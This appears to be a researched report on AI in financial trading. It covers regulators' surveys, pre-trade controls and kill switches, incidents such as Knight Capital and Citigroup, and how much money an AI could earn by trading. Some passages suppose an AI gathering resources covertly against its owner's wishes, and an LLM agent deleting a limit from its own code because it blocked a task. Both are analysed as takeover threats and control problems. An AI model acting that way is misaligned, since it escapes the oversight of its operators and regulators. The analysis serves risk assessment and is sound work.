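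The three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that British firms reported in 2026. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of firms built on foundation models (large general-purpose models) from outside companies, most often OpenAI's. Shared suppliers could make many firms' agents act alike. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England is concerned about agents that respond to similar information.

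The British Treasury has designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, so regulators oversee the resilience of their services. It has not designated OpenAI. Oversight of resilience can reduce the risk that a cloud failure stops many firms from trading, but it doesn't check a model's trading decisions.

Specialist trading firms probably depend less on vendors than these figures suggest. In the 2025 Dutch survey, 68% of AI users ran their systems on commercial clouds, but the firms that combined a cloud with their own computers were mostly proprietary traders. Firms that profit from predicting prices slightly better than their rivals also have good reason to keep their models private.

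### How to measure authority directly

None of the published results shows how much money AI systems control. The British percentages on agents weight every firm equally, so a bank that lets an agent trade £10 billion counts as much as a small insurer whose agent reorders office supplies. If 2% of firms used autonomous agents, those agents could, at the extremes, control half the industry's money or none of it.

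The sample may also be biased, because 91 of the 196 British respondents did not complete the full questionnaire. The 80% with agents is too high for the whole industry if firms proud of their AI were more likely to finish, and the 2% is too low if firms with risky agents preferred not to discuss them with their regulator. The regulators present the results as evidence only about the firms that took part.

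The surveys also rely on firms' descriptions of their own oversight, which firms have a reason to make sound strong. ACM, the Dutch competition regulator, found in a study of wholesale energy markets that traders often only monitor an algorithm's performance. A firm could report this as human oversight even though no one approves any order. Of the firms that completed the British survey, 94% had a company-wide AI policy or standard, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems.

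Regulators could ask firms a more direct question, such as "What is the largest amount of money your software could move from one investment to another today without a person approving the individual trade?" Firms would answer separately for fixed rules, learned models, adaptive models and LLM agents. They would also report how much money each type actually moved over the past year and who could raise its limits.

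In a hypothetical example, one firm has 200 agents that write research but can't place orders, a second has a learned model that can move £20 million without approval, and a third runs an index fund whose software can trade £1 billion by a fixed rule. Only the first would clearly report having agents in the British survey. If asked directly how much money their software can move, the first would answer zero, the second £20 million under a learned model, and the third £1 billion under fixed rules.

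In answering the question, a fund and its broker might both report the same order, so each firm should count only the decisions it makes itself. Approval can also be a formality. If a manager accepts 3,000 proposed trades with one click every morning, the model has much of the authority even though a person approves every trade. Regulators could therefore also ask how many proposals people rejected or changed.

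The Bank of England runs its survey every other year, so its next chance to ask about AI's authority in trading may be two years away. It already regards trading as one of the uses of AI that matter more for financial stability. European regulators could ask sooner, because firms that trade by algorithm must assess their systems and controls every year. The AFM collects validation reports on these assessments from some firms, and AI is one of its priorities. But the assessments wouldn't cover a fund where a learned model picks every share and a trader enters the orders by hand, because European rules don't count that as algorithmic trading.

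## Risk controls and kill switches

On a stock or futures exchange, an order from an AI system passes through the same automatic checks as an order from a program that follows fixed rules. The checks don't depend on how the software reached its decision, so they can limit a model's trading even if nobody fully understands the model. They work best against orders that are far too large, too frequent or too far from the market price.

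### One order and the checks in its way

Suppose the pension fund runs its own execution algorithm and sends the orders through its broker's connection to the exchange, an arrangement called direct electronic access. The next child order should be for 1,000 shares at $50.01. Because of a fault, the algorithm tries to buy 20,000 shares at up to $53, although the last trade was at $50. With invented limits, the order gets this far:

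| Where | Check | Limit | Faulty order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Shares per order | 25,000 | 20,000 | Passes |
| Fund | Value of the order | $2 million | $1.06 million | Passes |
| Fund | Price collar | 10% above the last price | 6% above | Passes |
| Broker | Credit the fund has left | $5 million | $1.06 million | Passes |
| Broker | Price collar | 5% above the last price | 6% above | Blocked |

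A price collar rejects orders priced too far from the market. The fund's own collar was too loose to catch this error, but the broker's collar caught it. If the order had been priced at $52, it would have passed every check in the table, and the fund could have overpaid by about $40,000.

Some checks cover many orders at once. A position limit caps the total holding in a share. A message limit caps the number of orders, changes and cancellations in a given time. An execution throttle switches an algorithm off after a set number of trades until a person turns it back on. These checks can stop a program that is stuck in a loop, even if each of its orders is small.

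Exchanges have their own checks. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires European trading venues to limit how many orders each member sends per second, run pre-trade controls and have a way to manage volatility.

An order that passes a bank's checks can still cause a loss after the exchange rejects it. The *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup from the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, describes such a case from May 2018. A client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares of one company to Citigroup from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell that number at the same closing price. Its system sent both orders whole, and the exchange rejected them, as intended, because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and got the first part, for 2,000,000 shares with no price limit, into the closing auction.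 With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

After a trade, a clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. It requires its members to deposit margin, money that covers losses if a member fails. If the margin on a $50 million futures position is 5%, the deposit is $2.5 million. A 2% fall in the price costs the holder $1 million, which is usually due within a day. If a member can't pay, the clearing house may close its positions. Margin therefore limits how large a position a firm can hold, but it is collected after the trade, so it can't stop a mistaken order.

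### Stopping a system or a whole market

A kill switch cancels a system's open orders and stops it from sending more. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all venues. ESMA adds that a single decision by the firm should be enough to do this. To cancel the right orders, the firm must know which algorithm, trader or client each one came from.

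A kill switch does not reverse completed trades. If a market maker has sold 10,000 borrowed shares and has an open order to buy them back, the switch cancels that order and leaves the firm exposed to a rising price. A firm may therefore hesitate to use it, particularly when staff don't yet know which system is at fault.

Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, though neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends the day's trading at any hour. Separate price bands block trades in a single share at prices too far from its average over the previous five minutes. A halt gives people time to find out what is happening and buyers time to return, but investors who need to sell can't.

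### Who must have which controls

In the United States, brokers are responsible for risk controls on share trading. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which covers a broker's own trading and the orders customers send through its market connection. The broker must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits for a customer or for the broker itself. It must also block orders that have the wrong price or size or look like duplicates. Each year, the broker must review the controls and its chief executive must certify them.

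RTS 6, which supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, requires any investment firm that trades by algorithm to control the risks. Its pre-trade controls must include price collars, maximum order values, maximum order volumes, message limits and execution throttles. The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor the algorithms in real time. The firm must also test its algorithms before using them and assess its own compliance every year. Britain kept the same rules after leaving the EU.

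The CFTC chose a lighter approach for American futures. Its Regulation AT, proposed in 2015, would have required trading firms to run their own controls, made some of them register and given the agency access to their source code. Firms objected strongly to the source code provision. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted three principles that bind the exchanges instead. An exchange must have rules to prevent and limit disruptions from electronic trading, put every electronic order through its own pre-trade controls and promptly report significant disruptions to the CFTC.

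### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, a fund manager with a $75 billion portfolio set out to sell 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures, worth more than $4 billion, to protect against a falling market. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), a summary of the official investigation, reports that the manager used an algorithm set to sell at 9% of trading volume, regardless of price or time.

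Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Over the same minutes, all long-term sellers, including the algorithm, sold about 80,000 contracts net, while long-term buyers bought about 50,000. Without the algorithm, sales and purchases would have roughly balanced. High-frequency traders took up much of the difference at first. But the algorithm responded to rising volume by selling more, as CNNMoney (2010) reported, even though heavy volume didn't mean there were enough buyers. The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, which briefly erased about $1 trillion of market value.

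At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the exchange company CME paused E-mini trading for five seconds. CME's chairman testified to the US Senate that the price was 1,056.75 when trading reopened and 1,097 three minutes later, a rise of almost 4% (Duffy, 2010). The Dow ended the day down 348 points.

The algorithm kept selling until 2:51. If it completed the order, it sold about 40,000 contracts in those last six minutes, at more than twice its earlier pace. Prices still rose because buyers had come back, so the selling alone can't explain the crash. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit in a market already nervous about Europe.

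CME defended the order in a statement that the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) reproduced. CME noted that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the algorithm ran. CME earns fees on such trades, and its comparison is weak because much of that volume came from traders who bought and resold within minutes. The gap of 30,000 contracts between long-term sellers and buyers is a better measure of the pressure on the price.

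No pre-trade control malfunctioned. Each child order was legitimate, so checks on individual orders correctly let it through. The algorithm itself lacked a limit, such as an instruction to stop if the price fell 2%. Market-wide halts didn't trigger, because their thresholds at the time were too high.

Within weeks of the crash, the exchanges and the SEC introduced trading pauses for single shares. They later replaced these with the present price bands and lowered the first threshold for a market-wide halt to a 7% fall. CME Group (2010) also called for an end to stub quotes, which market makers posted at absurd prices, such as a penny, only to meet their duty to quote. Some shares had traded at those prices during the crash, and the SEC banned stub quotes later that year.

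### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight's loss came from old code on one computer. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces it to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg.

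In July 2012 Knight installed new code on its order router for an upcoming New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the marker that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, seven servers handled customers' orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders because it did not register that the parent orders were already complete.

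At Knight Capital, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, for over 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the loss brought the firm close to bankruptcy. Knight merged with a rival the year after the loss.

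The average trade was for about 100 shares, so no ordinary limit on order size would have caught the error. Comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it could have, but Knight had no such check. A position limit could also have caught it. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a limit of $2 million, and the final positions came to more than 3,000 times that. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. Staff had to watch the positions on a screen that didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was busy.

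Knight's staff also had chances to intervene. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the incident, technicians tried to fix the problem while the router stayed connected. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so even a perfect kill switch might have gone unused for some time.

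Rule 15c3-5 had already been in force for about a year, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it. They had mostly confirmed that existing controls worked and had not considered what would happen if the router itself failed. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, capital limits and incident response.

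### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A London trader at Citigroup wanted to sell a basket of European stocks worth $58 million. At 8:54 a.m. the trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader checked the total in a field that multiplied the units by the index price. Because the price feed was down, the system used −1 as the price, and the field showed negative 58 million, close enough to the expected number. A warning window then listed 711 messages, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode all the soft blocks at once.

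The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the amounts that later checks stopped:

| Stage | Stopped | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created | | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks at order entry | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Immediate checks in the algorithmic trading system | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Suspensions during trading | $163 billion | $26 billion |

The controls stopped about 94% of the basket. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount, before the trader cancelled the rest at 9:10. Some of those sales came from orders that the system suspended partway through. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The loss would probably have been far larger if the trader hadn't chosen a VWAP algorithm, which was designed to spread the sales over the whole day and so left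 time to find the mistake.

The most important missing control was a hard block on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. London had only a soft block at $100 million, and without price data it couldn't calculate the basket's value. The warning about this was at the bottom of the 711 messages. London did have a hard block on orders for each company's shares, but its $2 billion limit was about 12,000 times the average order in the basket the trader had intended. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million.

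Monitoring failed too. The team responsible for the algorithms was on leave, and its replacement didn't pass on 284 alerts about oversized orders. A second team's software filtered out most of the suspension alerts. That team emailed a colleague at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later. The two British regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018.

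### Recent supervisory findings

Supervisors have since found that most firms have the required controls but don't always manage them well. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money, all of which had adequate pre-trade controls. At some, however, it wasn't clear who was responsible for the controls, and compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders. Some firms tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions, and some that used outside suppliers' algorithms didn't understand how the suppliers had developed them. The FCA required formal assurances of improvement from two of the ten, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request.

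The review doesn't discuss AI, but its findings matter for AI too. A compliance officer who can't question a hand-written algorithm will find it even harder to question a learned model with 1,000 inputs. Historical tests are also less reassuring for a learned model, because it may respond to unfamiliar conditions in ways nobody programmed.

ESMA's 2026 guidance, which followed an EU-wide review prompted by the crash of May 2022, covers AI, although ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses it. Under the guidance, firms should allow for the risks of signals from deep learning, reinforcement learning or generative AI when they set pre-trade controls, even if a conventional program turns those signals into orders. They should also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently class algorithmic trading as a high-risk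 use, so its strictest requirements don't apply, but the list of high-risk uses comes up for review every year.

Knight's error began with old code and Citigroup's with a typing mistake, while the seller in 2010 used a fixed rule. No public case of similar size shows how well modern controls work when a machine-learning model goes wrong.

### What passes every check

Limits on price, size and speed leave three kinds of harm largely untouched.

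Losses can build up while every order stays within its limits. A model that loses 0.1% of its capital each trading day will lose about 22% in a year without sending an unusual order. A loss limit, which switches a strategy off after it has lost a set amount, can catch this. Knight had such limits for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router that failed. A loss limit can also switch off a sound strategy during an ordinary run of bad luck.

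Small orders can be harmful. In Dou and colleagues' simulation, programs colluded by trading less than competitors normally would, so a maximum order size could not detect the collusion. Manipulators can also mislead other traders with small orders, and surveillance teams and prosecutors mostly deal with this manipulation afterwards.

The hardest problem is trading that is harmful only when many firms do it at once. If 40 funds use similar models and each sells $100 million of futures within 20 minutes, together they sell about as much as the fund manager did in 2010. Each fund may be well within its limits, and each broker sees only its own customers' orders. An exchange sees more, but not what the same firms are doing on other markets. Price bands and halts are the main automatic defence against correlated selling because they work without anyone having to identify the cause, but they act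 only after prices have moved a long way.

### Who can change the limits

A limit restrains a trading system only if neither the system nor the people who profit from its trades can raise it at will. Under ESMA's guidance, a trader may not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, without a thorough review of the limit first, and may not split a blocked order into smaller pieces to get around it. When a client trades through a broker's connection, only the broker may set or change the broker's controls. In the pension fund example, neither the fund's staff nor its algorithm could widen the 5% collar that blocked the faulty order.

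Authorised changes can be dangerous too. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the bank's execution desk raised this threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the threshold again until after the incident in May 2022, when the control suspended only eight orders. If the change had carried an expiry date, the bank would have had to reconsider it.

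Software can also adjust limits automatically. ESMA considers it good practice, where feasible, for firms to update pre-trade controls during the day as market conditions and the effect of their own orders change. But if a program sets the price collar in proportion to recent volatility, a faulty algorithm whose own trades triple that volatility will widen a 5% collar to 15%, just when the firm needs the tighter limit. A fixed outer limit that only risk staff can change would prevent this.

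Where a limit is enforced matters more when the trader is an LLM agent. ESMA recommends writing hard blocks into the algorithm's code where possible, which is sensible for a program that can't alter itself. But an agent that can edit and run code might remove a limit stored in its own program, by mistake or because the limit blocked its task. Many of the firms in the FCA's review run their checks on a separate internal server that every order must pass through. If the agent has no access to that server, it can't send an order above the limit even if it rewrites its whole strategy.

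## How much money and market power an AI could gain by trading

Pre-trade controls limit the damage an AI system can do with bad orders, but they don't stop it from making large profits. Writers on AI takeover, in which AI systems would seize control from people, have long expected such systems to seek money, and trading is an obvious way for software to earn it.

### The case for trading

The philosopher Bostrom (2014) argues in *Superintelligence* that almost any long-term goal gives an agent a reason to acquire resources, since they help with nearly everything. One of the six "superpowers" he describes is economic productivity, which would let an AI buy influence, services and hardware. He also mentions subtle manipulation of financial markets as a possible route to power. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats money as a form of power that a misaligned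 AI might seek. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could afterwards run hundreds of millions of copies of it.

Trading suits software unusually well. The work is entirely digital and needs no factory, customers or reputation. Results arrive within days or even seconds, and a method that works for one share can often be tried on thousands of others just by adding computing power.

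If a share typically moves 2% a day, an AI would need to pick the right direction only about 55% of the time to gain an average of 0.2% a day on its bets. If it started with $1 million and earned 0.2% every trading day, its money would grow by about 65% a year and reach $10 billion after a little more than 18 years. If it borrowed enough to hold positions worth five times its own money, it would reach $10 billion in less than four years, ignoring interest and losing streaks.

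The LLM agents tested so far have shown no such edge, but a far more capable system might have one. The calculation also leaves out the effect of the AI's own trades on prices, and it assumes that competitors, lenders and governments don't interfere.

### What a large trade costs

An order's market impact grows roughly with the square root of its size. *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018) gives this square-root law as

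I(Q) = Yσ√(Q/V)

Here Q is the size of the order, V is the share's daily trading volume, σ is its daily volatility and Y is a constant near 1. I(Q) is the average price change between the first of the order's small trades and the last. If $1 billion of a share changes hands each day and σ is 2%, buying $10 million of it raises the price by about 0.2%. An order four times as large raises the price only twice as much, but the buyer pays the increase on four times as many shares, so the total cost of the increase is eight times as high.

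The evidence for the square-root law is strong. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024), a complete survey of the Tokyo stock exchange, supports an exponent of exactly one half for all shares. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) found the same exponent for Apple's shares, with a Y of about 0.7, or 0.34 after a correction to the way it reconstructed large orders from anonymous data. Bouchaud notes that the law also held in the 2013 bitcoin market, where market makers competed much less. *Co-impact* (2018) found that the law works well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume.

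The average cost is lower than the final price change because the early purchases are cheaper. As Bouchaud also notes, the price rises with the square root of the amount bought so far. The buyer therefore pays, on average, two-thirds of the final increase. If e is the edge, the average gain on a position before impact costs, the expected profit from one trade is

eQ − ⅔YσQ√(Q/V)

Profit is highest when the trade size is Q = V(e/Yσ)². At that size, price impact takes two-thirds of the gain, leaving a profit of eQ/3. With an edge of 0.2% and Y = 1, the best trade is $10 million and the profit is about $6,700. An AI that made this trade once a day in each of 1,000 such stocks, 250 days a year, would earn about $1.67 billion a year.

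The answer is very sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them:

| Change | Best trade in each share | Profit a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $1.67 billion |
| Edge of 0.1% | $2.5 million | $0.21 billion |
| Edge of 0.4% | $40 million | $13.3 billion |
| Y = 0.7 | $20 million | $3.4 billion |
| Y = 0.34 | $87 million | $14.4 billion |
| The AI pays the full final price change on every share | $4.4 million | $0.74 billion |
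| The AI pays impact costs twice, to buy and to sell | $2.5 million | $0.42 billion |

Under the square-root law, doubling the AI's edge multiplies its profit by eight, because it earns twice as much per dollar and can trade four times as many dollars. People who expect a superintelligent trader to be far richer than any human trader can therefore accept the law, as long as they believe the AI's edge would be several times larger.

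But some of the other assumptions are very generous, including the assumption that the 1,000 bets are independent. If they were, the AI would make about $6.7 million on an average day with a standard deviation of only $6.3 million, which gives an annual Sharpe ratio of almost 17. Real bets tend to fail together, for example when many of them depend on the same industry. An average correlation of just 0.01 between their results would reduce the ratio to about 5.

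The calculation also assumes that the edge is equally large in every share and never shrinks. In practice, rivals notice the same patterns and can buy or build AI models too. An AI's edge depends on how much better its forecasts are than those already reflected in the price, so a large improvement in AI that reached every trading firm at once might give none of them much advantage.

An AI also can't multiply its profit by running more copies of the same strategy. *Co-impact* found that similar orders placed at the same time move the price like one combined order. Suppose four copies each buy $10 million of the share in the example. Their combined $40 million raises the price by 0.4%, so each copy buys at an average of 0.27% above the starting price, which is more than the 0.2% edge. Each loses about $6,700, as much as a single copy would have made alone. Copies would be more useful for finding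 new edges.

### The most profitable traders so far

Renaissance's Medallion fund probably has the best long-term record of any trading fund. In *The Man Who Solved the Market*, Zuckerman (2019) reports that it returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and 39% after fees. Yet Renaissance has kept the fund at around $10 billion in recent years and pays out its profits. At that size, a 66% return is $6.6 billion a year. If the fund could have reinvested all its profits at that rate, $10 billion would have grown to about $1.6 trillion in ten years. The most likely reason for the cap is that the fund's strategies have limited capacity, meaning they can trade only so much before their own effect on prices uses up the profit.

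Jane Street earns much more, with a Wall Street record of $39.6 billion in net trading revenue in 2025. According to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026), the firm had only 3,500 employees and beat JPMorgan, its nearest rival, by 11%. But this revenue includes gains on long-term investments as well as income from buying and selling in markets, and Jane Street was an early investor in AI companies such as Anthropic.

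The latest figures are higher but more erratic. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reported in mid-August that Jane Street had made more than $40 billion so far in 2026, even after losing about $15 billion in July. 凤凰网's *罕见爆仓，华尔街巨头巨亏1000亿，发生了什么？* (2026) gives the same amount for the previous twelve months, so one of the two reports has the period wrong. Hudson River Trading, a rival, made $11.4 billion in the second quarter, nearly as much as in all of 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*. Such firms earn more when prices swing widely, so an upper limit based on a calm year would be too low.

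These sums can be compared with the cost of computing. The Bank of England counted about $450 billion of AI-related debt issued in 2026 by the start of October (Dina 2026, *‘Not everybody always wins’*).

| Trader | Amount in a year | Compared with $450 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the example | $1.67 billion profit | 0.4% |
| Medallion, at 66% on $10 billion | $6.6 billion profit before fees | 1.5% |
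| Citadel Securities, 2025 | $12.2 billion revenue | 2.7% |
| Hudson River Trading, 2025 | $12.3 billion revenue | 2.7% |
| Jane Street, 2025 | $39.6 billion revenue | 8.8% |

Debt is only a rough measure of what frontier computing costs, since companies also pay for it out of their income. On this comparison, even a trader as successful as Jane Street could not finance the industry's expansion by itself, but an AI would not need to. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour each, $1.67 billion would rent about 76,000 advanced processors for a year. That would be enough to run many copies of a model, although the leading companies could still outspend the AI many times over.

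An AI company can raise money faster from investors than by trading. Investors lend to such companies or buy their shares because they expect profits years from now, whereas trading provides money only once it has made a profit. Trading would matter most to an AI that couldn't raise money openly, such as one acting against its owner's wishes.

### Knowledge that nobody else has

The $1.67 billion estimate assumes many small edges of the kind funds find in prices and company data. An AI that makes discoveries could briefly have a much larger edge, because it would know something no other trader could know yet.

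Suppose an AI finds that a company's main product has a fatal flaw, and that the shares will drop by 5% when the news comes out. According to the formula, the best trade would be more than six times the daily volume, far outside the range in which the square-root law works. If the AI instead sells only $100 million of borrowed shares, or 10% of the daily volume, price impact costs it about 0.4% and it makes $4.6 million, nearly 700 times the profit on one of the ordinary trades. But it can trade on each discovery only once, so it would need about 360 a year to earn the same $1.67 billion.

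A discovery that affects a whole market would be worth more. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). The companies had told the American government first and saw no immediate threat to the public. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reports that Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply around that time.

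Anyone who knew about the announcement in advance could presumably have profited by betting against bitcoin, though this doesn't show that anyone did. Other news may also have contributed to the fall. The bettor wouldn't have needed a way to break bitcoin, only a correct guess about how other traders would react.

The law restricts some of this trading. An employee who secretly trades on an employer's unpublished discovery may be guilty of fraud or insider trading, while independent researchers can often trade legally on their own findings, as some short sellers do. The legality of trading on an AI's discovery would depend largely on who owned the discovery and whether the trader owed anyone a duty to keep it secret.

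### Who owns the profits

Software generally can't own property, so the profit from an AI's trades legally belongs to the person or company whose account it uses. An AI could still control the money in practice if the owner followed its advice, or if it held the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet.

Bayern (2014), a legal scholar, argues in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that a person could bring a program closer to ownership by setting up an American limited liability company, binding it to follow the program's decisions and then withdrawing as its only member. The program would then control a company that can own assets and sign contracts. Courts probably would not accept this for long, because many states dissolve a company that has no members. An AI might more easily find a person willing to act as the owner for a fee, but that person could take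 the money or go to the police.

Borrowing would let an AI grow faster, but it would also give lenders power over it. Situational Awareness, a human-run hedge fund that bets on AI companies, is an example. According to 凤凰网, it held about $11 billion of shares in the memory-chip makers Micron and SanDisk at the end of June 2026, roughly a quarter of its net assets. In July, Micron fell by 29% and SanDisk by 47%. The fund had borrowed heavily, and when its lenders demanded more cash, it sold most of its listed shares to Citadel at a discount of about 10%.

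Citadel's main fund had gained only about 0.45% that month before the deal, and it ended the month up 5.9%. An AI could lose its fortune to a better-funded rival in the same way, even if its forecasts were right in the long run, because its lenders wouldn't wait for the forecasts to come true.

### Surveillance and seizure in India

Governments can also take trading profits. Jane Street had made $4.3 billion from trading in India in a little over two years, according to Fortune (2025). On 3 July 2025 India's markets regulator, SEBI, barred four of the group's companies from the market and demanded 48.4 billion rupees, then about $570 million, in alleged unlawful gains (*Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group*, 2025).

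SEBI accused Jane Street of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, on days when options on the index expired. SEBI alleged that the firm bought bank shares in the morning, which pushed up the index, while placing a much larger options bet that the index would fall. Later in the day, according to SEBI, the firm sold the shares and the index dropped. The firm could lose money on the shares and still make a large profit overall. Kansal (2025), an Indian lawyer, writes that SEBI's order covers 18 expiry days between January 2023 and March 2025.

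If the allegations are true, a trader can get around the square-root law by deliberately moving prices in one market and profiting from the move in another. For an ordinary trader, that price impact is a cost. An AI told only to maximise profit might discover this method on its own. But unlike a secret wallet, a large position in listed options leaves records that an exchange can connect to an account.

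Jane Street denies manipulation. Its lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal in October 2026 that the shares in the index moved regardless of its trading and rose when it sold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). The firm has also argued that earlier investigations by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange found no evidence of manipulation, according to Kochuveedan's *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (2026).

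As of 21 October 2026, the tribunal had not ruled on whether Jane Street manipulated the index. Jane Street deposited the money in a blocked account, which lifted the trading ban under SEBI's terms, but by early October it had not resumed trading in India. The firm wants SEBI to hand over full order records, including the identities of the traders on the other side. SEBI argues that it has already provided everything it relied on, and that the identities are irrelevant because it hasn't alleged collusion. The tribunal reserved its decision on the records on 21 October, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026).

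SEBI secured the money before proving its case or hearing from the firm. An AI that depended on ordinary brokers and banks would face the same risk. But the order came two and a half years after the first of the 18 days. A trader that didn't want to stay in the country could have moved its profits elsewhere by then, so surveillance would have to be faster to stop an AI that didn't care about keeping its access to the market.

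### Moving prices without owning much

An AI could disrupt markets without any wealth of its own. Suppose 1,000 people each let a copy of the same model manage $100,000 of shares in one company, and all the copies sell on the same day. If the company is worth $100 billion and $1 billion of its shares trade each day, the $100 million they sell is only 0.1% of the company but 10% of the daily volume. With Y = 1 and a volatility of 2%, the square-root law predicts that the price will fall by about 0.6%, reducing the company's market value by roughly $630 million. The fall could be larger if the copies sell within minutes, because the law describes orders that traders split into small pieces and spread out over time.

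None of that $630 million goes to the copies or their owners, who get a worse price because they all sell at once. Traders who move prices can therefore lose money by doing so, unless they have also placed a bet that gains from the movement.

Whoever controls a widely used model could have this kind of power. Simonian suggests that prices will increasingly reflect the dominant algorithmic interpretation of the news. If so, a developer that changed how its model reads company reports could shift prices through its customers' trades without owning any shares. A model that acted against its developer's wishes might do the same. Both are inferences, as there is no known case of either.

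Bank of England officials warned about similar behaviour in 2026. In June, deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that AI agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison, and that this might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said that agents might collude or make it harder to find someone to trade with (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

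In its own assessment later that month, the committee warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond, according to Business Quarter. This could happen even if every agent worked as intended, so testing agents one at a time wouldn't rule it out. The committee considers the present use of agents in systemically important functions limited, and wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

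Traders can crowd into the same positions without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that hedge funds trading with borrowed money follow similar strategies in many government bond markets, and that their sales probably contributed to a rise in French bond yields. Spillovers to other markets, including British government bonds, were limited. Identical AI agents could make such episodes more frequent, because human managers differ in temperament and in what they read.

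Nobody knows how much more frequent, because nobody has observed a large market in which agents control much of the money. The Bank and the BIS Innovation Hub are trying to find out with Project Logos, which puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in simulated markets.
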